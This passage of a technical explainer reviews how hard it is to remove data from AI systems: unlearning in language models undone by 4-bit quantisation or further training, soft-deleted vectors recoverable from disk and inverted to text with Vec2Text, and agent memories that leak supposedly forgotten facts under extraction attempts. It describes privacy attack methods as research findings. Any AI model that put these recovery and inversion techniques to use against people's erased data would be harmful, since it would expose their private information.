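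In both TOFU and MUSE, the model learns the forget set by fine-tuning, just before the researcher tries to remove it. The model learned the newspaper's articles during pretraining, mixed with 10 trillion other tokens. A method that fails on these benchmarks is unlikely to work for the newspaper, but one that succeeds on them may still fail to remove the articles.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, ran gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE and then compressed the edited models. The table below shows some of their results for the news articles. Each cell gives the number for the model at full precision, followed by the number after rounding to 4 bits.

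| Model | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Retraining baseline | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 |

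The baseline never saw the forget set but still scored 20.8 and 33.1 at full precision, so the goal is not a score of zero. Gradient ascent alone reached zero on everything by making the model unusable. With a retain term, both methods stopped the model from reciting the articles in the forget set, but it also lost about a third of its knowledge of the articles it was supposed to keep.

### How rounding brings the text back

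Companies often compress a model before deploying it. Quantisation does this by rounding each weight to the nearest of a small set of values, so that it can be stored in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4. With 4 bits there are only 16 such values.

At full precision, models edited using methods with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge that Zhang and colleagues were trying to remove. After 4-bit rounding, they kept 83%. Rounding undid the edit to the NPO model. In the table, its rounded version scores 33.2, 51.4 and 48.2, nearly the same as the rounded original's 34.2, 54.4 and 48.2.

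The arithmetic is simple. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, calculated that the narrowest step between neighbouring 4-bit values in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, is about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴. They also estimated how far an edit can move each weight without doing much harm to the retain set. If the developer tolerates a rise of 0.02 in the retain loss and shares the edit equally among *N* weights, each weight can move by at most about

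√(2 × 0.02 / N)

For a model with 8 billion weights, the edit changes each weight by 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1/380 of the step between permitted values. If, for simplicity, all steps are 0.00084, a weight of 0.01 rounds to 12 steps, or 0.01008. After the edit the weight is 0.0100022, which still rounds to 0.01008. The edit changes the rounded weight only if the original was almost exactly halfway between two permitted values, which is true of about one weight in 380.

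By the same formula, each edited weight could move a full step only if the edit changed fewer than 60,000 of the 8 billion weights.

This estimate explains the 4-bit result better than the 8-bit one. Steps at 8 bits are 16 times finer, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is still more than 20 times the estimated edit. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that 8-bit models behaved much like full-precision ones. Real edits are probably spread less evenly across the weights than the formula assumes. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) compared a 7-billion-weight model before and after gradient ascent with a retain term and found that 83% of its weights had not changed. The average change over all weights was 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the weights that changed must have moved by about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ on average, which is a few 8-bit steps but only a fifth of a 4-bit step. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from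 different models.

Khan and Sohel also report that rounding weights to 4 bits brings removed data back, while rounding to 8 bits does not. They fine-tuned an adapter on Llama 3 8B to remove TOFU authors and simulated rounding its weights. At 4 bits, accuracy on the forget set rose from 0.028 to 0.262 for gradient ascent and from 0.008 to 0.151 for a version with a retain term. At 8 bits, it did not rise for any method.

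I would not rely on the 8-bit half of this.

NPO also scores zero after rounding, even though it had not removed the authors in the first place and scored 0.636 at full precision. The rounding has therefore spoiled the model's answers, so a zero doesn't show that forgetting survived. The results from Zhang and colleagues are better evidence that 8-bit rounding does little harm.

The 4-bit result also seems to depend on exactly how a company compresses its model. When Khan and Sohel merged the adapter into the main weights and compressed the model with standard software, 4-bit rounding lowered the score for gradient ascent from 0.070 to 0.014, while 8-bit rounding raised it to 0.110, the reverse of their simulation. The developer therefore needs to test whether an edit survives in the version that its customers use.

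### A little more training

Further training can also restore the data, even when the training is unrelated to the forget set. Khan and Sohel trained the model that had lost the TOFU authors through gradient ascent for 50 steps on 200 general-purpose instructions. Its accuracy on the forgotten authors rose from 0.028 to 0.436. The new training data didn't include those authors, so the information must still have been in the weights. Any customer who fine-tunes a model for their own purposes might restore removed data by accident.

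Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied this by making 100 successive removal requests to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights. Gradient ascent cut its accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 9.1%, and on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2%. They then trained the damaged model briefly on the forget set, which raised the two figures to 80.0% and 65.0%.

The 80.0% is weak evidence by itself, because a model can relearn a text it sees again. The recovery on the retain set is stronger evidence, because the model regained those abilities without training on the retain set. The model's internal activity also returned close to its original pattern. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

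A learning rate six times higher made the loss permanent but ruined the model, which scored about 2% on both sets even after the extra training. Adding a retain term did not make the method easy to control. After 100 requests at the lowest learning rate, accuracy on the forget set was still 78.8%, so the model had forgotten nothing. At a rate less than twice as high, accuracy was below 4% on both sets.

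Xu, Yue and colleagues found one case of what they call "seemingly irreversible" forgetting that preserved most of the model's performance. They combined gradient ascent and a retain term with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 51.4%, a large drop. This test was also easier than the others because the extra training did not include the forget set.

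### Edits built to survive rounding

If small edits vanish, a developer can make larger ones in fewer places. Zhang and colleagues train only the parts of the network that respond most strongly to the forget set, at a higher learning rate. On the Harry Potter novels, this cut the verbatim score of the 4-bit NPO model from 66.0 to 0.0, but the knowledge score on the retain set also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. The same fix did much more damage with gradient ascent, where the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

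MANSU, a method from Sadhu and colleagues, uses circuit attribution to trace which parts of a network cause it to give particular answers. It edits only about 3% of the weights and leaves alone those that matter most to the retain set. It then enlarges any change smaller than a full 4-bit step to that size.

MANSU lowered a model's accuracy on four-option questions about hazardous biology from 76.3% to 43.0%, and 4-bit rounding lowered it further to 39.0%. The edit therefore survived rounding, but guessing would give 25%, so the model evidently still knew a good deal. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 60.3% to 57.3%. Ordinary NPO did nearly as well on the same model, which scored 44.3% on the biology questions, 42.3% after rounding, and 56.3% on the broad test. The main experiments used models of up to 8 billion weights and tested rounding but not further training, which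 is the harder test for most methods.

Mishra and Mehreen's method, QUAIL, works on the outputs by requiring the edited model's raw scores on each forget example to differ from the original's by at least half a rounding step. They report that forgetting then survives 4-bit rounding on MUSE and on a collection of misinformation from Twitter. They argue that a gap in the outputs guarantees weight changes large enough to cross a rounding step. This explanation is less convincing, because gradient ascent already changes outputs a great deal through weight changes far too small to cross one.

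Khan and Sohel simulate rounding during the edit itself. Their model scored 0.044 on the forget set after simulated 4-bit rounding, and zero after 50 steps of unrelated training. But the model is not much use, because its accuracy on the authors it was supposed to remember was 0.045, compared with 0.521 after plain gradient ascent. They present it as proof that durable forgetting is possible, not as something to deploy. None of the settings they tried on TOFU combined strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to 4-bit rounding.

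### Facts that appear many times

The planning report's address and the election result differ in how often they appeared in the training data, and this affects how well an edit works. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating some ten times as often as the rest. They then used gradient ascent to remove facts such as a person's employer.

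The edit seemed to work equally well for frequent and rare biographies when the model was asked direct questions, with scores below 20% for both. But when the model was given the opening of a biography to continue, it still scored about 20 points higher on the frequent ones. This suggests that the model had kept much of the fact even though it could no longer answer the question.

The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public. Krishnan and colleagues compared common and rare facts about capital cities, books and other subjects, and found the rare ones easier to remove. Among the small models, the gap between failing to answer and actually forgetting grew with model size. Di Gennaro and colleagues saw no such worsening in a different family of models. As those models grew, scores on the forget set stayed about level and scores on the retain set improved. They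 tested exact copying and paraphrased questions, but the completion test may catch knowledge that questions miss, even paraphrased ones.

This is fairly good news for the woman, whose address appears on perhaps seven pages.

### Refusals and filters

A developer can also settle for suppression, for example by training the model to reply "I don't know" to certain questions. When Krishnan and colleagues tried this on their invented biographies, the model learned to refuse, but it still completed at least 98% of the text correctly when given the opening of a biography.

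An output filter is separate software that checks each answer before the user sees it. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't damage the model's other abilities, and the developer can add a new entry in minutes. But a filter has to recognise what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who could remove every picture of Spiderman from an image model but would then need a filter trained to recognise him. To block the woman's address, the developer has to keep it, or some coded form of it, after she has asked for its erasure. A filter that looks for exact text will also miss an address that the model spells out in words or splits between two answers. And anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

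Bogen and colleagues group most unlearning methods for generative models, including those that change the weights, with filters. Such methods make an output less likely but don't guarantee that the data has stopped influencing the model. More broadly, they argue that removal and suppression serve different aims, and that succeeding at one doesn't mean succeeding at the other.

Even a model retrained without a person's records can reveal something about that person. If a user gives it a few facts about them and asks about their health, the model might guess correctly from what it learned about similar people. A filter that hides a person's data without removing it probably won't satisfy a law or contract that requires removal.

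Lasting suppression would be enough for someone who only wants to prevent disclosure. But rounding the weights to 4 bits has brought back data that an edit had suppressed, and so has 50 steps of unrelated training.

### What the newspaper and the woman can expect

An edit could stop the model from reciting the newspaper's articles, at least at full precision. The MUSE results suggest that it would also make the model worse at neighbouring news. That gives the developer a reason to change the weights as little as possible, but rounding undoes small changes. The newspaper could ask the developer to run the verbatim test on the compressed model that customers use, and to repeat it after every round of training. A low score would not prove that the articles no longer influence the model. If the developer has already published the weights, it cannot control what other people do to their copies.

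The woman has a better chance of getting what she wants, because she mainly needs the system not to give out one rare fact. The developer could edit the weights using every page it can find that contains her address, and add a filter in case the edit fails. The filter probably matters more to her, since editing the weights doesn't remove the copy of the planning report from the retrieval index.

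## Deleting from a retrieval index

The developer's question-answering product holds the planning report in several places. The original file is in a document store. The index holds, say, four passages from the report, two of them with the woman's address, along with their embeddings and metadata such as the headline. A search graph links each embedding to similar ones. The product may also cache recent answers to repeat them without a new search. It probably runs on several replicas, which are live copies of one database, and the operator makes regular backups.

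A delete command usually gives the database an identifier, and searches soon stop returning the matching passages. Much of the rest can stay as it was:

| Copy | After an ordinary delete command | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | Unchanged | A separate deletion, plus a purge of old file versions |
| Passages and metadata | Hidden from searches, but possibly still on disk | Rewriting or overwriting the files |
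| Embeddings | Hidden from searches, but possibly still on disk | Rewriting or overwriting the files |
| Search graph | Links to the passages often remain | Repairing or rebuilding the graph |
| Cached answers | Unchanged | Clearing the cache |
| Replicas | Updated after a delay | The same cleanup on every replica |
| Backups | Unchanged | Expiry, or destroying the key if the operator encrypted them |

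Even deleting the original file can take two steps. According to Databricks' *Remove unused data files with vacuum*, deleted records can remain in old data files until a cleanup command removes them, and that command skips files younger than a set age. A cache typically stores each answer under the user's question, so a command to delete the planning report won't remove a cached answer that quotes it. The simplest fix is to clear the whole cache, which only means repeating some searches.

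### Why databases hide a passage before removing it

If the index holds 10 million passages from many publishers, comparing a question with each one would be slow, so many databases search a graph instead, commonly a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph. Each embedding is a node with links to a few dozen close neighbours. The bottom layer contains every node. Each higher layer contains far fewer nodes than the one below, so its links cover longer distances.

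A search starts at a node in the top layer. The software measures how far each of that node's neighbours is from the question, moves to the closest, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer than the current node. It then continues from that node one layer down. In the bottom layer it keeps a list of, say, the 64 best candidates. It follows the links of the closest candidate it has not yet tried, measures the distances to the nodes it finds, and again keeps the best 64. Once it has followed the links of everything on the list, it returns the top few.

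To add a passage, the software runs this search to find the new node's neighbours, then links the node with them. Removing a passage is harder because, as Wu, Jin and colleagues explain in *MERIT* (2026), each node stores only its outgoing links, so the address passage has no list of the nodes that point to it. The software has to find those nodes and give them new links, or later searches may fail to reach some passages. Storing links in both directions would double the link data and complicate every update.

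In tests on 10 million vectors, Wu and colleagues found that adding a vector to an HNSW graph took 0.022 milliseconds and removing one with an existing repair method took 0.048. On Vamana, a related type of graph, adding took 0.072 milliseconds and removing took 0.217 or 1.009, depending on the method. Their own method finds and repairs only some of the links to a removed vector and uses version numbers to make searches ignore the rest, which brings removal time close to insertion time.

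These differences matter to a service that constantly replaces passages, but they hardly excuse failing to honour a withdrawal. The newspaper's 5,000 articles come to about 20,000 passages, and removing them would take about 20 seconds even at 1.009 milliseconds each.

A bad repair can also damage the index. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) reports that after many deletions and insertions, some nodes become unreachable, so searches miss passages that are still in the index.

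Many databases use soft deletion, which marks a record as deleted but leaves its contents in storage. Searches may still pass through the record. *Beyond Output Filtering* (2026) tested this in Faiss, a widely used search library. Hiding deleted vectors from the results didn't reduce the number of distances the software calculated. With 70% of the vectors deleted, all 100 audited searches still calculated distances to deleted ones. A newspaper that had demanded no further use of its articles could reasonably object to this, even though users wouldn't notice it.

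Users may notice worse search results if the deletions are concentrated on one subject, as they would be if a local newspaper withdrew consent. The same study removed vectors region by region and compared Faiss's filter with a method that repairs the graph and never scores a deleted vector. The repaired graph found 4.3 to 42.2 percentage points more of the correct top ten results than the filter did.

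Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) go further in *Ghost Echoes*, arguing that a deleted record keeps shaping search results through the links that formed around it. This is possible in principle, but their main measurement doesn't establish it. They averaged the embeddings of the top five results before and after deleting the top one. In 53 of 54 comparisons, the average moved further than when they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. But losing the top result would move the average even in an index that kept no trace of the record. The shift also survived a full rebuild of the index, which suggests that it came from the record's absence and not from anything the record left behind.

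### Recovering deleted vectors from disk

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) looked for soft-deleted records in storage. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia extracts into ChromaDB, an open-source database, and deleted 500 of them with the standard command. ChromaDB then returned nothing for those identifiers, but its folder on disk had not shrunk. They opened the index file directly with the graph library that ChromaDB is built on and recovered all 500 embeddings almost unchanged.

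This attack requires the raw files, so someone who can only ask the product questions cannot carry it out. A dishonest administrator could, and so could anyone who obtains a stolen backup or finds a badly configured cloud folder.

The evidence on the other two systems is weaker. The type of Faiss index in the study has no delete command, so the result shows only that vectors remain when nothing removes them. The researchers could not read the file format of Weaviate, another database. They inferred that the vectors were still there from a rise in disk use from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. Weaviate's *Vector index* describes a cleanup of deleted entries that runs every 300 seconds by default, so the increase may only be the record of deletions awaiting cleanup.

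A user's post on Weaviate's forum, *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup*, suggests the opposite. The user complained that disk use never fell, even though logs from January 2025 show a completed cleanup of 162,375 deleted entries. This evidence is also inconclusive, because a database can keep emptied space for reuse.

### Turning embeddings back into text

An embedding has enough capacity to store a short text, even though its several hundred or more numbers look anonymous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token takes about 16 bits, so a 32-token sentence takes about 500 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers, at 32 bits each, has 24,576 bits.

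Embedding inversion reconstructs a text from the numbers in its embedding. The best-known method, Vec2Text, comes from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). One model makes a first guess from the embedding, such as "A local woman objected to the housing plan". The software then computes the embedding of the guess. A second model receives the original embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a better version, perhaps "A Mill Lane resident objected to the housing plan". *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes the same loop of guessing and correcting, which can continue until the embeddings stop getting closer.

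Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, but only some of the information in texts of up to 128 tokens. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapted it to newer commercial embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the adapted version recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly, apart from capitalization. With an embedding model from Mistral, the rates were 31.6% and 18.5%. The health prompts were not medical records, and they may have been easier to recover because so many begin the same way.

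An attacker may not need much preparation. Elaasar and Lopes trained their two models for about 62 hours on five graphics cards to attack the OpenAI embeddings. Some newer methods need no such training on stolen pairs of texts and embeddings. But all the reconstruction attacks reviewed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked pairs.

Chakraborttii and colleagues used a ready-made version of Vec2Text on their deleted vectors. The results depended heavily on the kind of text:

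| Deleted records | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 46.4% of places, 25.5% of people's names, 6.2% of organisations |
| 1,000 invented clinical records | 73.4% of genders, 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth or record numbers |
| 1,000 synthetic patient histories | All ages and genders |
| 100 real intensive-care notes | Almost nothing |

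The gender figures are the weakest evidence, since guessing would get about half of them right. The surnames are better evidence because when the researchers ran the attack on 200 random vectors, it produced many names but never the right surname. They also tested the 50 most distinctive deleted records, whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered identifying details from nine.

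They recovered much less of the wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reconstructed Wikipedia extracts overlapped with the originals by 0.207. Even that score overstates how much they recovered, because any two pieces of fluent English share some words. In a later test, they added so much noise that the embeddings bore no relation to the text, and the overlap was still 0.073. The invented clinical records scored only 0.085. On the real notes, which doctors had written in shorthand, the score was about 0.005. Further training on medical text and a more thorough search raised it to 0.232 on the notes held back for that test, so the wording of such notes may become easier to recover.

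Passages in an index are usually longer than the texts Vec2Text handles well. An attacker might recover the woman's street or town from a deleted embedding, but the failure on dates of birth and record numbers suggests that her house number would probably not be recoverable. The passage itself is a greater risk to her, because the index stores it as ordinary text beside the embedding, and an attacker can read that text if it also stays on disk.

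### What current databases do

To free the space, a database has to rewrite its files without the deleted records, a process called compaction. Its timing varies by product.

Chroma's *Delete Data* says the command deletes an item's embedding, document and metadata, but the Ghost Vectors test shows that deleted data remained in the index file on disk. Operators can rebuild the index with a tool described in Chroma Cookbook's *Maintenance*. By default, the tool keeps a backup of the old index, which operators would also have to delete to erase the data. A separate command shrinks the main database and blocks all reads and writes while it runs. Chroma's *Vacuum* says this command is unnecessary in most cases, though a withdrawal of consent may be an exception.

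Qdrant divides its data into segments, and it marks deleted records but keeps them until it next rebuilds their segment. Qdrant's *Optimizer* gives a sample configuration in which a rebuild happens once more than 20% of a segment is marked. If the newspaper's 20,000 passages are spread evenly through 10 million, they make up 0.2% of each segment, so deleting them would not trigger a rebuild. Deleting the woman's two passages would not trigger one either. A rebuild for any other reason would still remove the marked records. An operator can force one by changing the settings of the search graph, but this puts extra load on the database for a long time.

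Weaviate cleans up every five minutes, which is much faster, but operators of large indexes can limit how many deleted entries each cleanup handles, so a big deletion may take several rounds.

Pinecone, a hosted service, always writes a new version of a stored file instead of editing it, and cleans up the old one later because a replica may still be using it to answer a query. Pinecone says it runs a routine cleanup every four hours, a broader one each week, and a monthly scan for files that a crash has left behind. If a customer deletes a whole index, Pinecone can restore it for 30 days. This protects customers from accidental deletion, but it also keeps the source's data for another month.

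Products that also search by keyword have a second index to clean. Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents* explains that Lucene, the software underneath many search engines, also first marks documents as deleted and then removes them when it merges segments. Until then, the index's word list keeps even terms that occur only in deleted documents, so an unusual street name from the planning report could remain there.

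### Making the deletion permanent

The most thorough remedy is to build a new index from the remaining passages, switch to it and delete the old one. Removal is exact because the new index never contained the withdrawn passages. The developer can reuse the remaining passages' embeddings, so only the graph needs building. At the 0.022 milliseconds per vector that Wu and colleagues measured, building a graph of 10 million vectors would take under four minutes. Text embeddings are often longer than the vectors in that test, so an hour or more may be realistic. By comparison, retraining the model in the earlier example would cost $7.4 million.

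Systems that cannot be rebuilt regularly can repair the graph in batches. *ANNLib* (2026) implements a method from an earlier system, FreshDiskANN, which collects marked records and later removes them together, recalculating the links around them. The operator still has to check that the software overwrites or discards the old contents, because they can remain on disk even when the graph is well connected.

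Neither method deletes data from backups. If the operator keeps backups for 90 days, the planning report stays in them for at least that long, and anyone who restores a backup containing it has to delete it again. A shorter retention period is a simple fix, but it leaves the operator with less protection against accidents.

Cryptographic erasure can reach backups sooner. The operator encrypts each record under its own key before copying it, and keeps the keys separate from the data and its backups. Destroying a record's key makes every copy of that record unreadable. The operator has to set this up before the first backup.

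Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a variant, epoch key rotation. Each user of the database has a key for the current period, or epoch. When a deletion request arrives, the system encrypts that user's vectors in place, destroys the key and creates a new one for later data. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and about 25 milliseconds for 5,000. Vec2Text recovered nothing afterward. The system also signs a receipt, but the receipt doesn't rule out that someone kept a copy of the key.

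The paper compares key rotation with a full rebuild, which took 2.25 seconds, and reports that the rebuild did nothing to stop recovery. The comparison is unfair because the paper assumes that the attacker copied the files before the rebuild, and it admits that key rotation doesn't protect vectors that have already been copied either. Against an attacker who obtains the files afterwards, a rebuild should work just as well as key rotation, provided the operator has destroyed the old index.

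The real advantage is therefore speed, but the method has drawbacks. The encrypted vectors remain in the graph as meaningless numbers, and searches found 90.4% of the correct top ten results. The researchers recommend physically removing the vectors later.

The deletion also depends on destroying the key. The researchers found that a key deleted from SQLite, a common small database, was still recoverable because SQLite marks the space as free without wiping it. They recommend overwriting the key in memory or keeping it in dedicated security hardware. An intruder with full control of the server could still take the key from memory before the rotation.

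A single key for the newspaper works if all 5,000 articles are withdrawn. But the woman needs only one report removed, and destroying the newspaper's key would also remove the other 4,999. Using a separate key for each record avoids this and took 8 milliseconds for the same 500 vectors, which seems a small delay.

Some operators might add noise to the embeddings in advance so that nobody can reconstruct the original text from them. In the Ghost Vectors tests, the lightest noise reduced the overlap between the reconstructed and original text to 0.083, near the level for meaningless vectors. But searches then found only 55.8% of the correct results, which made the index less useful for everyone.

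### When the model has also learned the article

After all this, the product can still correctly tell a user where the main objector lives. The search no longer finds any passage from the planning report, but the model that writes the answer was also trained on the report and may have memorized the address. The search may also find the other newspaper's reprint, which has its own identifier and which nobody asked the developer to delete.

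Deletion from the index is still the most dependable of the three kinds. Each passage is a separate record with an identifier, so the developer can list exactly what to remove. An index rebuilt without the passages is the same as one that never contained them, apart from chance differences in build order. Removing them also doesn't make anything else worse, as editing weights can. An operator can fix most of the problems with soft deletion by using some computing time and keeping track of the copies. An agent's memory lacks these advantages, since its notes may have no identifier linking them to the article.

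### Keeping restricted text out of the weights

A developer who expects withdrawals can train only on text that nobody is likely to withdraw and keep everything else in an index. Min, Gururangan and colleagues tested this design in *SILO Language Models* (2023). They collected 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text and trained models with 1.3 billion weights on parts of it. They put copyrighted books, news and other restricted material in a separate store, which the model uses only when it is running. A publisher can withdraw by having its text removed from the store.

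The researchers tried two ways of using the store. One gives the model retrieved passages to read, as the developer's product does. The other works one token at a time. For each token in the store, the software saves an embedding of the words before it. When the model is about to write a token, the software finds the stored contexts most like the current one and looks at what came next in each. It then mixes the two predictions:

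probability of next token = λ × share among stored contexts + (1 − λ) × model's own probability

Suppose λ is 0.3 and the model, which has never trained on the planning report, gives the woman's street a probability of 2%. If 80% of the closest stored contexts continue with her street, the mixture's probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 25%. Once the developer deletes the report, the closest contexts come from other articles. If none of them continues with her street, the probability falls to 1.4%.

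Min and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text in 14 subject areas. Without the store, the model was competitive on subjects in its training data but clearly worse on others. This is unsurprising, since the permissive text was dominated by code and legal documents and included only 0.2 billion tokens of public-domain news. Adding the store closed an average of 90% of the gap between this model and one of similar size trained mostly on restricted text. The token-by-token method did better than giving the model passages to read.

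The remaining 10% is a modest loss, but the models were tiny by current standards, and a model that predicts text well may not reason well about it. The better method also needs more storage and computation. The newspaper's 4 million tokens would need 4 million entries instead of 20,000 passages, and the software has to search the store for each token it writes. As with any other index, a soft deletion could leave the withdrawn text on disk.

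This design suits the newspaper better than the woman, because Min and colleagues sorted text by its licence and did not filter out personal information. If the council's minutes are in the public domain, they could go into the training data with her address in them.

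## Why agent memory keeps what it was asked to forget

Deleting the planning report from the developer's index does not affect the notes that the customer's research agent wrote after reading the report. The agent keeps adding to those notes as it works.

### The memory loop

When a message arrives, the software searches the agent's stored memories for related ones. It gives these to the model together with the new message and the last few turns of the conversation, and the model answers. The software then picks out what seems worth keeping, writes it to the store and usually computes an embedding so that a later search can find it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, express this loop as two equations, which in words are:

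answer = model(message, recent turns, retrieved memories)

new memory = write(old memory, recent turns, message, answer)

The model's weights never change, so whatever the agent keeps between sessions has to pass through the writing step.

The agent's own answers also go through the writing step. If the agent retrieves the woman's address and repeats it, the software may store the address again, with a new date and no link to the planning report. Unless the writing step can recognise a request to forget and delete something in response, it also stores "Please forget that the objector lives at 14 Mill Lane" as a new memory, which adds another copy of the address.

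After a few sessions on the planning dispute, the customer's store might contain these records:

| Record | Text | Written from |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "The main objector lives at 14 Mill Lane. The hearing is in March." | The agent's answer |
| Fact | "Main objector's address: 14 Mill Lane" | The message |
| Summary | "Prepared a briefing on the dispute. The objector's house, 14 Mill Lane, overlooks the site." | That day's messages |
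| Profile entry | "Planning dispute: March hearing, opposition led from 14 Mill Lane" | The fact and several summaries |

Each record has its own identifier, and deleting one leaves the other three. Systems differ in which kinds of record they keep. MemoryBank keeps every message and adds daily summaries. Nemori rewrites stretches of conversation as short narratives. LightMem doesn't keep the original text and merges its summaries later, so by then there may be no message left to delete.

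### Four operations called forgetting

Some systems rank old memories lower or drop them after a set period. This suits a one-time login code, but it depends on a memory's age and not on whether anyone wants it forgotten.

Other memory systems mark a fact as outdated when a newer one replaces it. The old fact stays in storage, much like a soft-deleted passage in a retrieval index, so an administrator can still check what the agent had on record last month. Ding and colleagues describe forgetting in current agents as changing what is retrieved rather than erasing data.

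*Deleting one entry* removes a record, though a product's "delete" may not do what a user expects. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) describes the delete operation in Mem0, a widely used memory system, as an overwrite that removes an old fact when a new one contradicts it. A user who withdraws an address without giving a new one would not trigger the overwrite.

*Deleting everything derived from an entry* would remove all four records in the table. The software can do this only if it has kept their lineage, a record of what each one was derived from.

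### Asking in conversation

Users deal with an agent by talking to it, so many will tell it to forget something. Xie and colleagues used BEMULA, a set of 50 long synthetic conversations containing 135 such requests, to test whether this works. The requests cover single facts, whole categories such as all financial information, periods of time, and conclusions that the user never stated.

Each conversation has a control version that is identical except that small talk replaces the requests to forget and the assistant's confirmations. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact after the control version. Otherwise, a system that never stored anything would score perfectly.

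A request to forget a fact passes only if the system stops giving out the fact, resists five kinds of attempt to extract it, still learns similar new facts, and still answers three questions about unrelated ones. Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems with up to three language models each, along with models that read the whole transcript. LangMem running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best, with two of 135 requests passing (1.5%). In 16 of the 19 combinations, no request passed.

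The pass rate is a harsh measure. Each request involves about 13 questions, so a system with an independent 80% chance on each would pass only 0.8¹³, or about 5%, of requests. The separate scores are more useful. These are for GPT-5.6-Luna:

| Memory system | What a request in chat can change | Facts forgotten | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message store | Nothing; it stores the request as another message | 14.7% | 67.3% |
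| Mem0 | Its update step may choose to delete a fact | 8.5% | 80.0% |
| SimpleMem | Only the notes on the stretch of conversation containing the request | 16.1% | 82.7% |
| LightMem | Nothing during the conversation; updates run later | 17.9% | 88.0% |
| A-MEM | It can rewrite related notes but not delete them | 33.0% | 59.3% |
| LangMem | It can delete notes that its search finds | 37.9% | 20.0% |

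LangMem forgot the most here, but it also deleted things nobody had asked it to delete, such as a user's street address. The 20.0% probably exaggerates these unrequested deletions, because LangMem may never have stored many of the unrelated facts. Even after the control conversations, it could answer only 50.4% of the questions about the facts the requests targeted. With DeepSeek's model, it forgot 40.6% and kept 74.0%.

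An agent's statement that it no longer has a fact is weak evidence of deletion. No system resisted more than 35.7% of attempts to extract supposedly forgotten facts, and many of these attempts needed no trickery. Mem0 with GPT-5.6-Luna resisted only 2.4% of indirect questions, such as what its notes suggest about a user's degree. Requests to replace an old fact with a new one seemed to work better, succeeding at least 61.9% of the time on the two stronger models. But the old value was often still in the memory store, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of attempts to extract it.

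The conversations are synthetic and all came from one generation process. Xie and colleagues made every request in chat and never called a system's delete function directly, so the results don't show that such functions fail.

Yang tested direct commands. On 1,000 simple cases, the memory store built into LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, passed 99.5% and Mem0 passed 88.8%. On 385 harder cases, with difficulties such as two people with similar email addresses or one person's name in two alphabets, LangGraph's store passed 62.9% and Mem0 passed 68.3%. When Yang had a language model choose which records each command covered, LangGraph's store and Yang's own both passed more than 91%. The two studies used different tests, but together they suggest that much of the failure occurs when the system turns the user's request into a delete command.

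Yang's test only searches the top ten results for forbidden words, so it would miss a fact that someone could infer from other records.

### Secrets that other messages give away

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied that problem in *MEMCUT* by placing 456 secrets they had designed in 15 fictional conversations, which averaged 2,893 turns each. Every secret has a disclosure that states it outright. About eight ordinary messages also support it, none of which gives it away on its own.

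Suppose the customer deletes the message containing the woman's address, but three others remain:

- E1: The main objector owns the village bakery.
- E2: The objector complained that building work would hurt trade at her bakery.
- E3: The bakery's owner lives above the shop, at 14 Mill Lane.

E1 and E3 together reveal the address, and so do E2 and E3. Deleting only E1 doesn't help, because E2 and E3 still reveal it. Deleting E3 breaks both pairs, so E3 is the *minimal cut*, the smallest set of deletions that removes at least one message from every revealing combination. In MemCut, the average secret has about 16 such combinations and a minimal cut of three messages, and no minimal cut is larger than five.

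The researchers measured recovery in two ways. In *native recovery*, the agent answers a question about the secret using its own search. In *residual recovery*, the same model answers the same question after receiving every surviving record written from the disclosure or the supporting messages. The question has four options, and the model may decline to answer. Recovery counts only if the model chooses correctly with the options in both orders.

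In a system that stores each message separately, residual recovery stayed at 96–99% after the researchers deleted the disclosure. Native recovery fell from 91–95% to 57–60%, which might lead a user to conclude that the deletion had partly worked. Across all five memory designs and four models, residual recovery stayed at 85–99%.

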